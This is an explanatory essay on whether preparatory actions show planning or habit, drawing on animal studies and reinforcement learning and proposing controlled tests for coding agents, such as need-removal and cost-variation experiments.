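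Such an agent prepares because of the later benefit, in the sense that the action would have a lower value if it had not led to that benefit in training. Premise 4 therefore holds for this agent, but premise 5 does not.

An agent may take a step that helps only much later because it has learned the step's value, without looking ahead. Learning that value may take more practice than learning the value of a step that helps immediately, because many other choices also affect the result. Once the agent has learned the value, using it takes no more computation, however late the benefit comes.

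Language models produce probabilities for what to do next instead of storing a table of action values, but reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities according to results, which can have a similar effect. A model probably won't have learned optimal values for every task, but the inference from preparation to planning ahead fails if it has learned good enough values for the tasks in which observers see it prepare.

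An agent can also simulate possible futures before it has to act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment to choose its next action, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between interactions. After background planning, the agent may act without using the model. Those actions don't count as lookahead in the sense used here, because the agent did not simulate the future when choosing them.

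### A backup before a risky edit

Suppose an agent has to make a risky edit. Making a backup costs 1. The edit gains 10 if it works, while a failure costs 20 without a backup and 0 with one. If the chance of failure is p, the expected totals are:

- Edit immediately: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
- Back up, then edit: −1 + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 10p

At a 30% risk, editing immediately has an expected value of 1, and backing up first has an expected value of 6. At a 1% risk, the values are 9.7 and 8.9, so editing immediately is better. The two options are equal when 20p = 1, which is a risk of 5%.

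An agent can learn to make a backup when 30% of edits fail without understanding what a backup does. Suppose it tries each option in 100 training runs, and 30 edits fail in each group. With a backup, 70 runs end with a total of 9 and 30 end with −1, for an average of 6. Without one, 70 runs end with 10 and 30 end with −20, for an average of 1. The agent only has to remember the two averages and choose the option with the higher one.

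The table compares three agents, with the expected total for each in brackets. The first counts only the immediate reward. The second uses average totals that it learned at a 30% risk and has not updated. The third calculates the expected totals each time, using the current risk.

| Agent | Risk is 30% | Risk falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only immediate reward | Edits immediately (1) | Edits immediately (9.7) |
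| Uses stored values | Backs up first (6) | Backs up first (8.9) |
| Looks ahead | Backs up first (6) | Edits immediately (9.7) |

At a 30% risk, the agent with stored values and the agent that looks ahead produce the same log. At 1%, the agent that looks ahead behaves like the one that ignores the future. Telling all three apart therefore requires each agent's choices at both risks. Psychologists used similar changes to settle the same question about animals.

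The agent with stored values loses only 0.8 per run when the risk falls, but it loses much more when the risk rises. If it learned its values at a 1% risk, it will continue to edit immediately when the risk rises to 30%, and earn 1 per run instead of 6. More training at the new risk would correct the values, but an agent in use may face the new risk before anyone retrains it.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, describes the same trade-off. Searching through possible futures when choosing an action takes more computation, but it lets an agent adapt to new situations.

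Changing the risk is an imperfect test. An agent that looks ahead will still make the backup if it wrongly believes the risk is 30%, so failing to adjust doesn't prove that it relies on stored values. An agent with stored values may also adjust correctly if its training included both safe and risky edits and it can tell which kind it is facing. For example, it might have learned one value for scripts with "preview" in their names and another for scripts with "migrate". A test of whether preparation depends on a later need therefore has to change that need in a way that training is unlikely to have covered.

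### Whether step-by-step choice is always short-sighted

Some researchers claim nearly the opposite of premise 5. They argue that agents that choose one step at a time, without an explicit search, cannot plan properly over long tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, treat ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a rule that gives each available action a score, û(s, a), and picks the highest-scoring action. They prove three propositions about this rule.

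The first result concerns an agent that follows a rule scoring action a above action b in some situation. For any number M, however large, there is an environment in which this agent earns 0 and the best possible choices earn at least M. In one such environment, neither action earns anything immediately, and each leads to a state with only one available action. That next action earns 0 after a and M after b. The agent chooses a, so it never gets the reward.

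The second proposition extends this to beam search, which keeps the B partial sequences with the highest total scores instead of one. The proof adds B + 1 useless actions that each score 1, and a good action that scores 0. Beam search discards the good action at the first step, before its reward appears.

According to the third proposition, an agent that simulates just one step beyond the immediate result can earn the full reward in environments where the scoring rule earns nothing. But Wang and colleagues show that an agent that considers only the next k steps of an H-step run can miss at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards of the largest possible size, because these rewards can come just after the last step it considers. For example, an agent that looks four steps ahead in a 21-step run could miss four of them.

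Wang and colleagues also tested these ideas on questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a film and its director. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows one link at a time toward the answer. They made sure a correct route always existed. The default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

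Some first steps were traps that had high immediate scores but led to places from which the agent could reach the answer only by a much longer route, or not at all. The researchers compared the scoring rule, beam search, a lookahead method that simulates two steps, and their own method, FLARE. At each decision, FLARE has a language model propose up to eight actions, simulates 16 paths of up to three steps, and has a language model compare the complete paths. It uses the results to rate the first action on each path, takes the best one, and plans again from the new position.

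| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. FLARE also helped a larger model, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of complex questions from 58.2% to 73.6% in one agent framework.

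These results are good evidence that immediate scores can be a poor guide to long tasks. They don't show that every agent without explicit search is short-sighted, because Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score includes future rewards. If the score were q\*, action a in their first proof would score 0 and action b would score M, so the greedy rule would choose b. In the proof, they fix the scores first and then design an environment in which those scores are wrong. This is a danger for an agent with stored values, such as the one that learned to skip backups at a 1% risk and then faces a 30% risk. But in the environment where it learned its values, the same agent can choose as well as one that searches.

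The experiment has the same limitation because its one-step method was designed to choose the link with the highest immediate score. The results show how badly those scores predicted where each link would lead, but not what a model could learn if training rewarded it for reaching the answer. The lookahead method also used the graph's true links to simulate each step, whereas a coding agent often cannot know what a script will do before running it.

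Wang and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of explicit search. A standard step-by-step agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, FLARE on 77.8%, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning, without FLARE's explicit search, on 77.4%. They classify the trained agent as having partial lookahead, so its success may not come from stored values alone.

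### Lookahead learned from rewards

Preparation doesn't prove lookahead, but an agent that learned from rewards may still look ahead. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) cites earlier work in which computation resembling planning emerged in networks that learned from rewards alone, without a separate model of their environment. Training can therefore produce a procedure for working out consequences as well as stored preferences. Knowing that a coding agent was trained with reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell which of these it uses when it copies a database before a risky command.

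## How animal and human studies separated planning from habit

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. An ape that carries a stick to a termite nest, or a jay that buries seeds, does something that is useful only later. The animal may be thinking of that later moment, or it may be following an instinct or repeating an action that brought food in the past (conditioning).

Observing animals in the wild, like reading agent logs, doesn't settle whether a preparatory action reflects planning or habit. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, reviewed about 25 hours of footage from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo. The chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems, and at underground nests they first punch a tunnel with a stout stick. They arrived with the fishing stem already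 in hand in 190 of 239 cases, and they never brought a tunnelling stick to an above-ground nest. This fits the idea that they had planned to visit a particular kind of nest. But the cameras often missed the moment when a chimpanzee picked its stem, so the researchers could not always rule out that it had already seen the nest by then. In an experiment, researchers can control what the animal has seen and which actions have earned it food.

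### The spoon test

The psychologist Endel Tulving took the idea for the spoon test from a children's story. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night, as Science News' *Mental Leap* retells it, she takes a spoon to bed in case the dream recurs. In the animal version, the subject learns about a problem, chooses among several objects before it can work on the problem, and has to keep the right one until it can.

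Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, trained bonobos and orangutans to get a treat out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable objects, sent it to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later the ape could come back and use the tool if it had brought it. Random choice would have produced the right object 25% of the time, and the apes did better. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, and that a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 when the wait lasted 14 hours. The apes also succeeded in a further experiment in which they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

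Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes had only learned to associate the tool with food. Apes that were new to the study could get a treat for bringing the right tool back, with no apparatus to use it on, but most didn't bring it. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the successful apes had saved the tool because they would need it later.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran a similar test on five ravens, birds that don't habitually use tools and have never been seen to barter in the wild. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token to a human for food. Later they chose from a tray that held the stone or the token among useless objects. In two of the experiments, the tray also held food they could eat immediately. The table gives the number of times they chose the useful object.

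| Wait before use | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath stress the birds' first trials. Three ravens took part in both the stone and the token conditions and two in only one, and the birds chose the useful object in all eight first trials. Four of the five also succeeded in the first task they faced, before they had experienced a wait or the consequences of a choice, so practice at saving things can't explain those successes. Kabadayi and Osvath also argue that a bird that simply liked the token would choose it equally often with a 15-minute wait or no wait, but the ravens gave up the food on the tray less often when they had to wait.

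### Choosing an object because it is valuable

All the successful animals had used the tool to get food before the test began. They may have taken it because they had come to value it, just as a person may pick up a coin without planning to buy anything. The other objects on the tray had never brought them any reward, so they had little reason to choose those instead.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which children saw a problem and then chose between two high-value objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they could remember which problem they had seen. A child of that age could therefore pass an ordinary spoon test just by choosing the object with the highest value.

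Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked out how far value alone could go by simulating the ape and raven studies. Lind's model contains two memories and a rule for choosing. One memory, v(S→B), holds the estimated value of doing behaviour B in situation S. The other, w(S), holds the value of being in situation S at all. When behaviour B turns situation S into S′, the model updates both:

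Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a plastic tube, and α is the speed of learning. The model then chooses each behaviour with a probability that rises with its v:

Pr(S→B) = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′))

The sum runs over all the behaviours available, and a small β makes the model explore more.

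The memory w carries value back from the food to the tool. Suppose α is 0.2 and food is worth 6, as in Lind's simulations, and ignore the small penalty that Lind attaches to each behaviour. On the first training trial, an ape takes a tube, reaches the apparatus, uses the tube and gets food. The apparatus gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but the tube gains nothing because the apparatus still had no value when the ape reached it. On the second trial, the tube leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the tube gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After the third trial the tube is worth about 0.62, and with enough practice its value approaches 6. The ape then takes the tube because of this stored value, and the model never predicts what will happen after the wait.

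Lind simulated 500 animals per study, giving them about the same training and test trials as the real animals and keeping the learning settings the same throughout. The simulated animals chose the useful object more often than chance in both studies, and the values they learned in training were enough to produce correct choices from the start of testing. The simulations also reproduced finer patterns from the real studies. Performance improved over the first two ape experiments and fell in the third, where the tool was a hook instead of a tube. The ravens outperformed the apes, which had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. When the tray held food with a value of only 2, the simulated ravens mostly left it because the token had gained a higher value.

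The simulation also counters Kabadayi and Osvath's argument based on the length of the wait. With a 15-minute wait, the simulated ravens got food only every second time they took the useful object, because taking it from the tray earned nothing immediately. Without a wait, every choice could lead directly to food. The simulated ravens therefore chose the object less often when there was a wait, as the real ravens did, even though the model did not represent how far off the reward was.

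The simulations did not match all the animal results. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, possibly because the real birds had long experience of objects and people. The largest mismatch was in a control experiment where apes could earn a treat by bringing back a tool they didn't need to use. Lind reports that the real apes brought it back 2 times in 16, fewer than in the simulation, and that two of the four apes never attempted the problem. Lind also had to guess some quantities, such as how often the ravens had handled the useless objects.

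Without w, Lind's model never learned to take the tool and came to prefer the small piece of food. A researcher who tests planning only against this simpler kind of learning will reject habit too easily. The full model shows that value learning can produce these results, but not that the animals relied on it. Lind claims only that nobody can rule it out.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in areas for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that the model meets this definition even though it can't simulate a future event.

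### A test in which every tool is valuable

Boeckle and colleagues wanted a test that an animal could not pass by taking the most valuable object. The team included researchers who had interpreted earlier animal studies as evidence of planning and others who had doubted that interpretation, and they preregistered the design. They taught New Caledonian crows to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook to work a food dispenser. The crows had therefore gotten food with every tool, and the right one depended on which device they would meet.

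The crows then learned a fixed schedule, always using the tube. A crow looked at the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one item from a tray holding a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of food, and ten minutes after that the door to the tube reopened. The stick was the best choice when the tube held meat, but in trials where the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, the crow did better to take the meat. Four of the nine crows completed all the training.

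For the test, the researchers replaced the tube with the platform box or the dispenser. The crows had never encountered either device in this timetable, where only the stick had ever led to food. A crow that chose by past reward would have picked the stick and scored zero. The four crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10. A bird choosing randomly among the five items would score at least 7 less than once in a thousand tests. Even if the crows had learned to ignore the ball and the food and were choosing among only three tools, the top three scores would still be significantly above chance.

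This is much better evidence of planning than the earlier studies provided, because one stored value per tool can't produce it, though an association between each device and its tool might. The five-minute gap shows that a memory guided the choice, but a crow that remembered the platform box might have been drawn to the stone because the two had gone together in training, without expecting to meet the box again. Boeckle and colleagues consider learning by association unlikely but can't completely exclude it. As a test, they suggest removing or destroying the device in full view of the crow before it chooses. A crow that anticipates the future should then take the food instead of the tool.

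Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, varied how many tools apes would need later. They gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans soft wooden boards that the apes could split into sticks. Each stick could push one grape out of one tube and was then gone. The apes had eight minutes with the boards before the tubes opened. In one condition all eight tubes held a grape, in another only one did, and in a third the eight grapes lay on a table and needed no tool. The apes prepared sticks mainly when they would need them. They could see as many grapes in the table condition as in the eight-tube condition, so excitement at the sight of food can't explain the difference.

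The number of sticks the apes made in advance poorly matched the number they needed. When eight would have been useful, they made fewer than two on average. Critics of the planning interpretation cite this as a sign that apes aren't sensitive to future conditions. The shortfall may have mattered little, since some apes could make a stick in five to ten seconds once the tubes were open and so still got most of the grapes.

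### Preparing for a need the animal doesn't have yet

A hungry ape that saves a tool for getting food is meeting a need it already has. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can prepare for a need or desire they don't currently have, as people do when they shop for breakfast after a large dinner.

The main evidence that animals can plan for future needs comes from birds that store food. Bräuer and Call describe an experiment in which scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one with food and one without. When the jays could store food in the evening, they put most of it in the compartment without breakfast. In a second version, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the jays stored in each one the food it would lack. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, add that the birds were not hungry when they stored the food.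 They also describe a study that used animals' tendency to tire of a food they have just eaten. Scrub-jays that had eaten their fill of one food still stored it if they would be tired of the other one by the time they came back.

Similar studies found no such pattern in Canada jays or Eurasian jays, though the methods differed. However, the review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* cites an experiment in which Eurasian jays did store food against their current appetite. Instinct is also a serious rival explanation, because these birds evolved to store food. A jay with an inborn tendency to store each food away from where it usually finds it would pass the test with two kinds of breakfast without imagining the next morning. Lind's model doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't represent changing appetites and Lind leaves food storing outside its scope. The hypothesis faces real counterevidence,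 but most of it comes from one species storing food, which is what it is best adapted to do.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal stops working for a reward that has lost its value. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them away from the lever. When the lever returns, a rat that presses to get pellets should press less from the start, while a rat that presses from habit should begin at its old rate.

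Lind's equations show why an animal relying on stored values fails this test. Eating too many pellets lowers u, the value of the pellets, but v, the value of pressing the lever, changes only after the rat presses and experiences the result. Until then, the rat acts on the v it learned before the pellets lost their value.

The lever therefore delivers no pellets during the test, a procedure called extinction. If it did, the rat could learn from tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and even a rat pressing out of habit would slow down. Lind recommends the same precaution for planning studies. The ravens earned food throughout their tests, so each success raised the value of the object they were supposed to be choosing for its future use.

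### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues published the two-step task in 2011 to separate these kinds of learning in people. One version has two rockets and two planets. Rocket A usually flies to the red planet, say seven times in ten, and otherwise to the blue one. Rocket B does the reverse. On each planet the player picks one of two options, each with some chance of yielding treasure. Then the player returns to the rockets and chooses again.

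Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on the blue planet by an unusual flight and finds treasure. A player who relies on stored values credits rocket A and takes it again, while a player who uses knowledge of the routes realises that the blue planet is now more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. If the blue planet's estimated value rises by 1, the expected value of A rises by only 0.3 and that of B by 0.7.

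| Last flight | Player who uses stored value | Player who uses knowledge of the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Repeats the rocket | Repeats the rocket |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Repeats the rocket | Switches |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Switches | Repeats the rocket |

These are tendencies, which researchers estimate over many rounds. Psychologists call the two patterns model-free and model-based, where the model is the player's knowledge of where each rocket goes. People show a mixture of the two.

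In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to language models as text, along with six other psychology experiments, and added the result of each choice to the prompt. They tested 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of LLaMA-2. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them. The commercial models that could solve the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was significantly more so. Larger models were more model-based than smaller ones, and asking a model to step back and consider the general problem first also made it more model-based.

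A high score shows that a model's choices depend on the routes as well as the rewards, which is useful evidence against the simplest form of habit, where the model only stores a value for each rocket. But the task is well known, and a model may have read about it, including which pattern of choices counts as sophisticated. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that programs generate many such experiments, so the exact questions are unlikely to be in the training data, but a model could still recognize the task's structure. A model that has learned the rule "after an unusual flight with treasure, switch" will make the same choices as one that works out where each rocket leads.

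A researcher could reduce this problem by changing the task's structure so that the published rule gives the wrong answer, for instance by reversing the rockets' usual destinations halfway through and telling the model. Even then, the task measures how a model learns from a series of rewards in its prompt. It doesn't involve choosing, in the middle of a long job, to do something now that will be useful ten steps later.

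### Which lessons apply to agents

The crow study has the most useful design for studying agents. Suppose a project contains a release guide, a database guide and an email guide, and guides of each kind have often been useful in other projects. If an agent opens the release guide when it has to prepare a release, and the database guide when it has to change stored records, it isn't just opening whatever was most useful in the past. But like the crows, it could still be matching a cue to what usually goes with it, since the word "release" appears in both the request and the file's name. Boeckle and colleagues' proposal to destroy the device applies here too, because a researcher can leave the cue in place and remove the need for the guide.

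Lind's method is harder to copy. Lind could simulate the ravens' training because it consisted of a few dozen trials, which Kabadayi and Osvath had described. Outsiders can't list the tasks on which a company trained a commercial model, so they can't calculate which habits to expect from it or be sure that a situation is new to it. Boeckle and colleagues, by contrast, knew exactly what their crows had practised in the aviary. Researchers can be more confident that a situation is new if they invent file formats and tools for it after the model was trained.

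Some precautions from animal studies matter less for AI agents. The ravens could learn from their successes during testing, but an agent's network normally stays the same while it works. If each run starts from a fresh prompt with no saved notes, the agent can't learn from one run to the next, so the researcher doesn't need to withhold rewards. A 17-hour delay tests whether a raven can remember, but an agent's earlier results stay in its prompt for as long as the harness keeps them, however much time passes. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis also has no clear counterpart, because an agent has no hunger that it must set aside to prepare for a different need.

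The greatest advantage of studying agents is that a researcher can rerun one from an identical state. Boeckle and colleagues tested four birds in ten trials each, and every trial left the bird with new memories. A researcher can start an agent from the same step a hundred times with the later need present and a hundred times without it.

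## Testing whether preparation depends on a later need

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the library program's loan period to 21 days and adds, "The release is on Friday, and you will write the release notes." An agent that opens `RELEASING.md` early learns what to call the notes file. In a second version of the task, the user writes "and Priya will write the release notes" instead. The files, the tools and the rest of the request are the same, but the agent has no use for the release guide. A researcher can run each version many times and compare how often the agent opens `RELEASING.md`.

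This is a need-removal test. It is a counterpart of outcome devaluation in animals.

### Measuring the gap

The preparation rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes the preparatory action before some point that both versions share, such as its first edit. The result of the test is a difference between two rates:

gap = preparation rate with the need − preparation rate without the need

An agent that always prepares or never prepares has a gap of zero. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure with the same property to test whether agents know when not to act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair share a simulated environment and differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero. The best of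 the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

The table shows invented results for two agents, with 200 runs of each version. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two rates, p₁ and p₀, is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₀(1 − p₀)/200).

| | Opened the guide when it had to write the notes | Opened the guide when Priya had to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 184 runs (92%) | 176 runs (88%) | 4 ± 5.9 |
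| Agent B | 142 runs (71%) | 24 runs (12%) | 59 ± 7.7 |

Most of agent A's early reads don't depend on the later need, since it opens the guide in 88% of the runs where the guide is useless. But the true gap between the two versions could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points, so the result doesn't prove that the need has no effect. Narrowing the margin of error to 4 points would take about 430 runs of each version. Agent A may also be able to look ahead and still open the guide every time, because reading a short file takes almost no effort. A test for needless preparation should therefore use an action that takes some effort.

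The cases differ only in who has to write the notes, so agent B's choice depends on that. A habit that responds only to the word "release" or to the file's name can't explain the choice. The comparison doesn't show whether agent B worked out that it would need the guide or had learned to open a guide whenever a user assigns it the matching job.

The margins cover only the variation between runs of a single task. To make a claim about an agent in general, a researcher has to calculate the gap for many tasks and see how much it varies among them.

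### What the two versions must share

The agent must be able to know about the need when it has the chance to prepare. If the user mentions the release notes only after the agent has finished, planning could not have led it to open the guide, so a gap of zero would not be evidence that it doesn't plan. The researcher should also check that the harness hasn't dropped the sentence about the release notes from the prompt before the agent has the chance to prepare.

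Both versions must also start from the same state, with the same harness and reasoning effort. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, these settings systematically change how an agent explores and checks its work. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a way to control the starting state. Three copies of an agent with saved notes continue from the same point. One has its original notes, one has the same files but empty, and one has the files filled with notes of similar length from a different task. All three have the same files and file names, so any consistent difference in success comes from what the notes contain.

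The two versions of the task must also have the same surface cues. If the researcher had removed the later need by deleting `RELEASING.md`, an agent that habitually opens files with that name would have shown a large gap in preparation between the versions even if it wasn't planning ahead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something close to a need-removal test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. But removing the door took away both the need for the key and the most obvious cue to fetch it, so a habit of fetching keys at the sight of a door would produce the same difference.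 A stricter version would keep a locked door in the grid but place it away from the route.

Cues did influence this model in another of their grids, which had two equally short routes, one of them passing over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

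### Changing the odds, the tools and the instructions

Removing the need is one of five ways to change a task so that lookahead, habit and prompted routine lead to different behaviour.

A researcher can instead vary how likely the need is, or how large a loss the preparation itself involves. For example, the agent might have to run a script that rewrites a database, and the user mentions that the script failed in either 2 or 60 of its last 200 runs. With the losses used earlier, 1 for a backup and 20 for an unprotected failure, copying the database first is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 5%. If the loss from copying doubles, the threshold rises to 10%. An agent that looks ahead should change when it makes copies as the threshold changes, while one that acts from habit should copy equally often at every level of risk and loss.

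Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) varied penalties in this way for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. The model had to write code that loads a data file without knowing the file's format, such as which character separates the columns. It could run a test that reveals one feature of the format, or guess and run its code immediately. Each test and each code run reduced the final reward, and the researchers varied the penalty for a code run relative to the penalty for a test. The model ran a test before its first code run at every penalty setting. It still did so after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, with rewards that included the penalties.

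Habit could explain this fixed routine, but so could missing information. When the researchers added estimated probabilities for each format to the prompt, the model began to adjust to the costs. The same thing happened in a simpler game, where the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to check a box before committing. When it could reason in writing, it matched the best strategy in 94% of games if it was given the probabilities and in 23% if it wasn't. The model could weigh costs against risks, but only when it was told the risks.

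Another option is to change which preparation works, so that the usual one is wrong. Agents usually prepare to run a Python project's tests by installing the packages in `requirements-dev.txt`. In the altered project, the user mentions that the test runner is inside `testkit.zip` and that `requirements-dev.txt` is only for building the website. Both files exist in both versions. An agent that works out what the test command will require unpacks the archive, while an agent acting from habit installs the packages. This is more informative than removing the need, because the log shows which preparation the agent chose as well as whether it prepared at all.

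In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) made agents' usual choices fail mid-session. Four models handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. After 40 turns, Ye continued each session in several copies. In one copy the reliable group stayed the same, and in another a group that had never been reliable took its place without warning. After the change, GPT-5.5 called no tool from the reliable group in 13% of turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 57%, compared with 2% and 19% in the copies without a change. Adding an instruction to switch groups after a failure eliminated these misses for GPT-5.5 but only reduced them from 61% to 52% for Gemini.

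In Ye's test, agents could discover the change only by failing, so the test measures how quickly they abandon a routine. In the `testkit.zip` task, the agent learns about the change before it prepares, so not knowing about the change can't explain a first mistake.

A researcher can also invent a dependency that cannot have appeared in the model's training data. Suppose the researcher writes a program called `marl` and gives the agent its documentation. `marl tally` saves the number of lines in the project. `marl seal`, which the agent must run at the end, prints a certificate with the number of lines the change added, which it calculates from the saved count. The documentation explains what each command does but gives no advice about their order. An agent that thinks through the two descriptions will run `marl tally` before its first edit, because otherwise the certificate will be wrong.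 In the control version, `marl seal` finds the original count without the saved one.

Changing only the names of an agent's actions can reveal a learned pattern. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions available to agents and kept the descriptions and tasks the same. AgentLM-14B had learned from successful runs that used the original names. Its score in a simulated online shop fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which lacked that training, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. But GPT-5 mini, which also lacked it, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols. Agents can therefore do worse with unfamiliar names for reasons other than habit, so the researcher should first check that the agent runs `marl tally` correctly when asked to.

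*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a further test. An agent explores an unfamiliar environment and then has to work in a version with one rule changed, so any routine it formed while exploring may be wrong.

Finally, a researcher can remove the instruction or harness feature that calls for the preparation. If `AGENTS.md` contains the line "Read RELEASING.md before you start", the agent probably reads the file early because of that line, and deleting the line would test this. Deleting it also shortens the prompt, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that prompt length alone can affect behaviour. Replacing the line with an unrelated one of the same length avoids this problem.

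Harness features are harder to remove one at a time. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, the file-editing tools block edits to unread files. When the researchers took those tools away and left the model with only a command line, they also removed this rule and the automatic error checks that follow each edit. They therefore interpret the comparison as the effect of the whole set of tools. Testing whether a model reads before editing by choice would require switching off only that rule.

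| Change to the task | Lookahead | Learned habit | Prompted routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the later need | Prepares less often | Prepares as often as before, if the familiar cues remain | Prepares as often as before, if the instruction remains |
| Vary the risk or the cost | Prepares when it is worth the cost | Prepares equally often at every setting | Prepares equally often at every setting |
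| Change which preparation works | Switches to the new one | Repeats the usual one | Does whatever the instruction names |
| Invent a dependency | Prepares correctly the first time | Doesn't prepare, or copies a familiar routine | Prepares only if the instructions ask for it |
| Remove the instruction or feature | Continues to prepare | Continues to prepare | Stops preparing |

Removing the instruction to prepare should come first, because leaving it in place can hide the effects of both lookahead and habit. This test can't distinguish lookahead from habit, since both predict the same result. Real agents probably prepare for a mix of all three reasons, so their preparation rates will fall somewhere between these predictions.

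### Bug reports about bugs that no longer exist

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an agent's main action instead of a preparatory one. Its benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers apply the developers' own fix to the code before the agent starts, then give the agent the original report. The correct response is to leave the program unchanged, though changes to tests, comments and documentation aren't penalized.

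The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, all of which now have successors. Given only the bug report, these agents made unneeded edits in 35 to 65% of cases, even though they had access to the project's history and its latest entry was the fix. Hiding the history and leaving the agent to set up its own test environment raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 35% to 50%.

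The researchers compared four prompts on two of the models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent changed code that was already correct.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The report, with a request to edit the code | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| The report, with instructions to reproduce the bug and then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
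| The same, but make no changes if the bug is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The edits depended to some extent on whether there was a bug to fix. When the bug was present, Sonnet 4.6 repaired it in 72% of cases from the report alone. A repair requires an edit, so it edited in at least 72% of cases with the bug, compared with 35% without it, a gap of at least 37 points. For GPT-5.4 mini with a request to edit, the same calculation gives a minimum gap of only 5.5 points, so most of its edits may have had little to do with whether the bug existed.

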